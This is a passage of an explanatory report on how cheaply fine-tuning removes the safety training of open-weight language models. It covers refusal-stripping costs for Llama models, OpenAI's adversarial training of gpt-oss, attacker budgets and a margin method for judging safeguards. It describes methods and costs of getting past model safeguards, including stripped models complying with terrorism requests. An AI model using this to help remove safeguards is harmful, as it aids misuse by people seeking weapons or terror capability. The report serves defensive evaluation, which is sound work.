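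Waiting for the knowledge to fade is hardly practical if it takes more steps than pretraining did. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead train a new network from scratch to copy the outputs of an unlearned model. Those outputs no longer show the unwanted knowledge, so the new network has little to learn it from. According to Rathi and Radford, the new network can match a model trained only on harmless data. The method still requires training a second model. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that the tests covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

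## What attacks have cost and what attackers are assumed to spend

A recovery curve shows how much effort an attack takes. To judge whether a safeguard would stop anyone, a developer also needs to know how much attackers can spend. Published attacks on refusal training have been cheap enough for almost anyone. Safeguards that remove knowledge take more effort to undo, so the assumed budget matters more. Published assumptions about that budget range from a few dollars to a billion dollars.

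### The price of removing refusals

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200. This covered renting one GPU and generating the harmful questions and answers used for training. The largest model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before the attack and 5 after it. It kept its general capability, scoring 63% on MMLU compared with 62% before. The team did not release its training data or its exact method.

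A year later, Volkov (*Badllama 3*, 2024) removed the refusals from Llama 3 with standard fine-tuning tools. This took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer techniques cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov estimates that this job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

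Part of the fall from $200 to $2.50 comes from which costs each team counted. Lermen and colleagues included the cost of their data. Volkov reused two collections from earlier projects, with about 18,000 and 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, and counted only GPU time. Volkov also counted any attempt to answer a harmful request as a success, even if the answer was useless.

Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that large open-weight models have also lost their guardrails within days of release. Researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, though the result is less certain at that scale and the stripped model often performs worse. Hadley tested two freely downloadable models with their guardrails removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

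Lermen and colleagues plotted refusals against training time for one model, Mixtral, which amounts to an early recovery curve. The other results are single points. Each comes from an attack that worked, so the compute it used is an upper limit on the compute-to-recovery.

### How model size changes the picture

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed refusals from models of very different sizes, including five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much danger the refusals were holding back, and estimated it with a product:

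effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP-Bio × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

The safety gap is the difference in a model's score, its compliance rate multiplied by its accuracy, before and after someone removes its safeguards. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the stripped models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on WMDP-Bio, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, the smallest would score 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 and the largest 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81. The gap therefore grows with size because larger models know more.

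A model that complied with 95% of dangerous requests but guessed every answer to the knowledge questions would still score 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.24, so the measure overstates the danger of models that know little. Dombrowski and colleagues treat the score as a rough proxy for danger, partly because the requests and the questions come from different tests. The models they tested had ordinary safety training but no defence designed to resist fine-tuning.

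The harmful fine-tuning used the same 51 examples for every model size, but larger models required more hardware. The toolkit can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on eight H100 chips, which would rent for about $24 an hour at late November 2026 prices. For the largest Llama, the team had to write separate code for a compressed copy and could not run its other method, which removes refusals without training.

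Fine-tuning also caused damage that did not show up in multiple-choice scores. On harmless trivia questions, a judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', though the loss was smaller for larger models. Removing refusals without training caused almost no loss. An attack could therefore count as successful under a general capability floor based on multiple-choice scores, even though the model had become noticeably worse at giving free-form answers.

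### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI attacked it with far more resources than any of these teams had. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who has good training software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but could not train a model of the same quality from scratch.

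They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With little tuning, refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its scores on general science questions. Further training then aimed to make the model as good as possible at either biology or hacking. The model had a web browser for the biology training and 264 practice challenges for the hacking training.

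Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The attacked model scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's strongest comparison model, on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests, the attacked model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival.

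Performance on hacking tasks barely improved. The original model already complied with hacking requests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. In the simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

OpenAI halved several biology datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but the model scored about the same on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. They did not test this, and they list adding the filtered documents back as a possible way to go further. This omission is important because restoring the missing text is the obvious attack on a filtered model. The team also describes its specialist training data as small and incomplete.

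This design fixes the budget and measures how capable the model becomes, whereas most papers on safeguards measure the effort needed to reach a set capability. It gives a good idea of how capable a rich attacker could have made gpt-oss in August 2025, but little idea of how cheaply a poorer one could have reached most of that capability.

### The budgets that defenders assume

Researchers who propose defences usually assume an attacker with far fewer resources. Tamirisa and colleagues gave 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit. At the step size O'Brien and colleagues used, 500 steps would take under two GPU-hours and cost about $13. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes freezing or encrypting a small part of a model's weights, assumes an attacker with one 80 GB GPU and about 100 harmful examples.

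In an early criticism of these limits, a commenter on an online forum objected that the developers of one 2024 defence had tested it against a single pass through 10,000 examples, which is tiny next to pretraining. The commenter argued that the budget could be at least $1 million if the worry is hobbyists who remove refusals, and would be closer to 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch for a state or a large terrorist group. One of the developers agreed that the attacks had been very small, but still thought it worthwhile to block attackers at every budget below the cost of training from scratch.

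Whether $1 million is a large budget depends on the model. Pretraining O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $46,000 in rented chips, so an attacker with $1 million could pay for more than 20 such runs, contrary to the usual assumption that attackers cannot afford pretraining. For that model, 1% to 10% of the pretraining cost is $460 to $4,600. An older estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* put GPT-4's training cost at $78 million, which makes the same range $780,000 to $7.8 million. A percentage of pretraining cost is therefore easier to apply across models than a fixed sum.

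AI companies' safety frameworks tend to describe attackers by skill. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Wallace and colleagues quote, defines its High level for biology by the help a model gives "novice actors" and specifies no budget for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. One covers people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and also specifies no budget. The other covers well-resourced teams, and a footnote gives the example of a program with "millions of dollars" and recent PhDs from leading universities. An earlier account of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company's existing safeguards mainly address attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise".

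*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, sorts attackers into five levels. The highest is roughly equal to 1,000 leading experts working for years with up to $1 billion for a single operation. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same five levels.

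| Source | Attacker | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Immunity* | user who fine-tunes a released model | one 80 GB GPU and about 100 examples |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | attacker with limited compute | 500 steps, as an example |
| Wallace and colleagues | skilled team with good training software | seven figures, in dollars of GPU time |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | novices | none |
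| Anthropic, lower level | people with basic technical backgrounds | none |
| Anthropic, higher level | well-resourced team | millions of dollars, as an example |
| Nevo and colleagues, top level | state-backed operation | up to $1 billion |

The sums in the last two rows do not translate directly into training budgets. RAND's levels describe thieves trying to steal weights that a company keeps secret, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model for free. Anthropic's well-resourced team has to pay for a whole weapons program, so only part of its millions could go to fine-tuning. Among these sources, only Wallace and colleagues give a sum for the compute to retrain a released model.

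### Reading a curve against a budget

To compare a safeguard with a budget, a researcher draws a vertical line on the recovery plot at the attacker budget and reads the worst-case envelope where the line crosses it. That value is the harmful capability an attacker could get for the money. If it is below the recovery threshold, the safeguard has held against the attacks tested. A ratio then shows how comfortably it held:

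margin = recovery cost ÷ attacker budget

A margin above 1 means the attacker runs out of budget before reaching the threshold. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker needs only a tenth of the budget. The amount needed and the budget must be in the same unit.

For example, when Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked TAR at five learning rates, their fastest run reached the threshold in 66 steps. The margin is 66 ÷ 500 = 0.13 against the 500 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues suggested. A single run at the lowest learning rate would have given a margin above 1, because TAR was still below the threshold at step 510.

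Censored runs need more care. Suppose a developer tests a model against three attack families and none reaches the threshold:

| Attack family | Testing stopped after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 GPU-hours | threshold not reached |
| B | 90 GPU-hours | threshold not reached |
| C | 30 GPU-hours | threshold not reached |

The test shows only that recovery takes more than 30 GPU-hours. The developer can't report more than 120, because attack C might have succeeded at 31. If the attacker has 20 GPU-hours, the margin is more than 1.5, and the safeguard has held. If the attacker has 100, the margin is more than 0.3. The true margin could be 0.4 or 40, so the developer doesn't know whether the safeguard would hold.

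The remedy is to run every attack past the budget. If B and C also fail to reach the threshold within 100 GPU-hours, the margin is more than 1. If C reaches it at 40, the margin is 0.4, and the developer has found a weakness. Zloczower and colleagues likewise warn that resistance at one budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. Even a margin of more than 1 applies only to the attacks tested.

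A margin in dollars also changes with rental prices. A safeguard that took 34 GPU-hours on H200 chips to undo would have had a margin of 0.78 against a $200 budget in early September 2026 and 1.17 in late November. It is safer to convert the budget to GPU-hours once, at a stated price, and keep that figure fixed.

Margins shrink as attacks improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. If the compute needed for attacks fell at the same rate, a margin of 10 would shrink to 1 in about 27 months. The real rate could be quite different. Volkov's history of refusal removal suggests a much faster fall, though that attack was very inefficient at first. Either way, a margin of 1.5 at release gives little protection to a model that will still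 be useful in two years.

### What else the attacker could do

An attacker can also take a cheaper route to a harmful model, which limits how much extra cost any safeguard can impose:

extra cost imposed ≤ cost of the cheapest alternative − cost of attacking the undefended model

Suppose stripping an undefended model costs $5 and a new safeguard raises that to $50,000. If another released model is about as capable and costs $200 to strip, the attacker will strip that one instead. The safeguard has then raised the attacker's costs by $195, although a test of the safeguarded model alone would show an increase of $49,995.

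**Using another released model** usually takes the fewest resources, and sometimes the attacker doesn't have to remove any safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On hacking and biology tasks, the model was only a few months behind leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it refused none of the tasks.

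Smaller models also keep catching up with older, larger ones. Volkov points out that three models with 65, 8 and 3.8 billion parameters, released over about a year, had nearly the same MMLU score. Since the compute for an attack grows with model size, an attacker can get nearly the same general ability from the smallest model with one-seventeenth of the compute per training token.

Developers can justify a release by arguing that similarly capable models are already available. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of their biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so they judged that releasing it would add little risk. They did not try to raise the other models' scores by attacking them, so those models could probably have scored higher. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous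 level without any one of them looking like a big step. If developers measure their safeguards only against what is already available, they have little reason to build stronger ones.

In **distillation**, the attacker trains a new network to copy a released model's outputs. The new network doesn't inherit obstacles built into the original's structure. Sakamoto and colleagues assumed that their attacker lacked the resources to distil an equivalent model. Distillation is little use against data filtering, because the new network can't copy biology that the released model never learned.

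The cost of training a model from scratch is the most that any safeguard can make an attacker spend, and for the largest models it has been far out of reach. The interview published by 80,000 Hours gives an estimate of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, an early Google model, and that figure excludes much of the cost of staff and infrastructure.

That ceiling is falling too. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, a training run that cost $78 million would cost about $3.5 million three years later at constant chip prices. That is within the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker, who it also assumed could not train such a model. The attacker would still need the data and the know-how, which may be harder to get than the chips.

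### Costs outside the curve

A curve plotted against GPU-hours leaves out several of an attacker's costs and one factor that helps the attacker.

The amount of data an attacker needs varies most. Removing refusals takes hardly any. Hadley cites a case in which ten harmful examples and a few dollars were enough to remove a commercial model's refusals through its developer's fine-tuning service. An attacker may need far more data to restore filtered knowledge, which took between 85 and 92 million tokens of biology text in Shilov and colleagues' tiny filtered models.

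Generating text is cheap if any text will do. In an unrelated experiment in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), 200 million tokens of synthetic training data cost about $120, while a training run on a 4-billion-parameter model cost less than two cents. The same data could be used for many models, but for a single model it was by far the larger expense. A commercial model would probably refuse to write text on dangerous biology, however, and Wallace and colleagues note that experts need to carefully select data for the most advanced abilities. Some of their biology datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have.

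Counting failed runs can change whether a safeguard holds. In the TAR example, an attacker who tried all five learning rates, and stopped each run at the threshold or at step 510, would have used 844 steps instead of 66. Against a budget of 500 steps, this raises the margin from 0.13 to 1.7, so the safeguard holds instead of failing badly. Once someone publishes a working setting, the lower figure applies to every attacker.

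The same is true of skill, because people can use an altered model without the expertise that undoing its safeguard may require. Volkov points out that the changes to Llama 3 fit in a file of less than 100 MB, which anyone can add to their own copy to remove its refusals at once. A good version of the 70-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed was publicly available 20 days after release. The curve should therefore be compared with the budget of the most capable person who would share the result, which may be far larger than the eventual user's.

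This is probably a bigger problem for refusals than for missing knowledge. Many hobbyists dislike refusals for harmless reasons and enjoy removing them. Far fewer people have a reason to spend months collecting virology papers to fill a gap in a model's knowledge of biology, and those who do may not want to publish the result.

The attacker also has to run the modified model. Hadley accepts that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too big for an individual's home hardware, but regards this as a logistical barrier that disappears once someone offers a copy with its safeguards removed as an online service. A developer who relies on size for protection is assuming that nobody will do this.

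### What developers disclose

Outsiders can estimate a margin only if someone has attacked the model and published the results, and developers rarely do. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. They checked for five kinds of safety work:

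| Kind of safety work | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace modified copies | 0 of 10 |

Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. The six that mentioned data selection gave it anything from a sentence or two to a full section, and some described data for later safety training, not filtering before pretraining. Of the image and video generators that Casper and colleagues also checked, two mentioned safety-related data selection and none mentioned anything else on the list. They say that developers who don't mention these techniques may not be using them, may be using them without saying so, or may be waiting for versions that work.

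The Future of Life Institute's company-by-company review, *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), reports that OpenAI released gpt-oss without tamper-resistant safeguards. OpenAI had measured what an attacker could do with the model and judged the result acceptable.

In July 2026, Hadley called on every developer of leading open-weight models to try removing its own guardrails before release and to publish the results. He wrote that he knew of no major release where the developer had done this. That overlooks OpenAI's study, which included such a test, but he seems right about other major releases. When British and American government institutes assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3 that month, they tested the version Moonshot AI was running, with its safety training intact. Moonshot AI published the weights days later, and according to Hadley nobody outside the company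 can say what the model does once someone removes that training.

Readers can't calculate a margin even from OpenAI's study. It plots one biology score against the number of training steps, which is close to a recovery curve. But it gives the attacker's budget only as a seven-figure sum, which could mean $1 million or $9 million.
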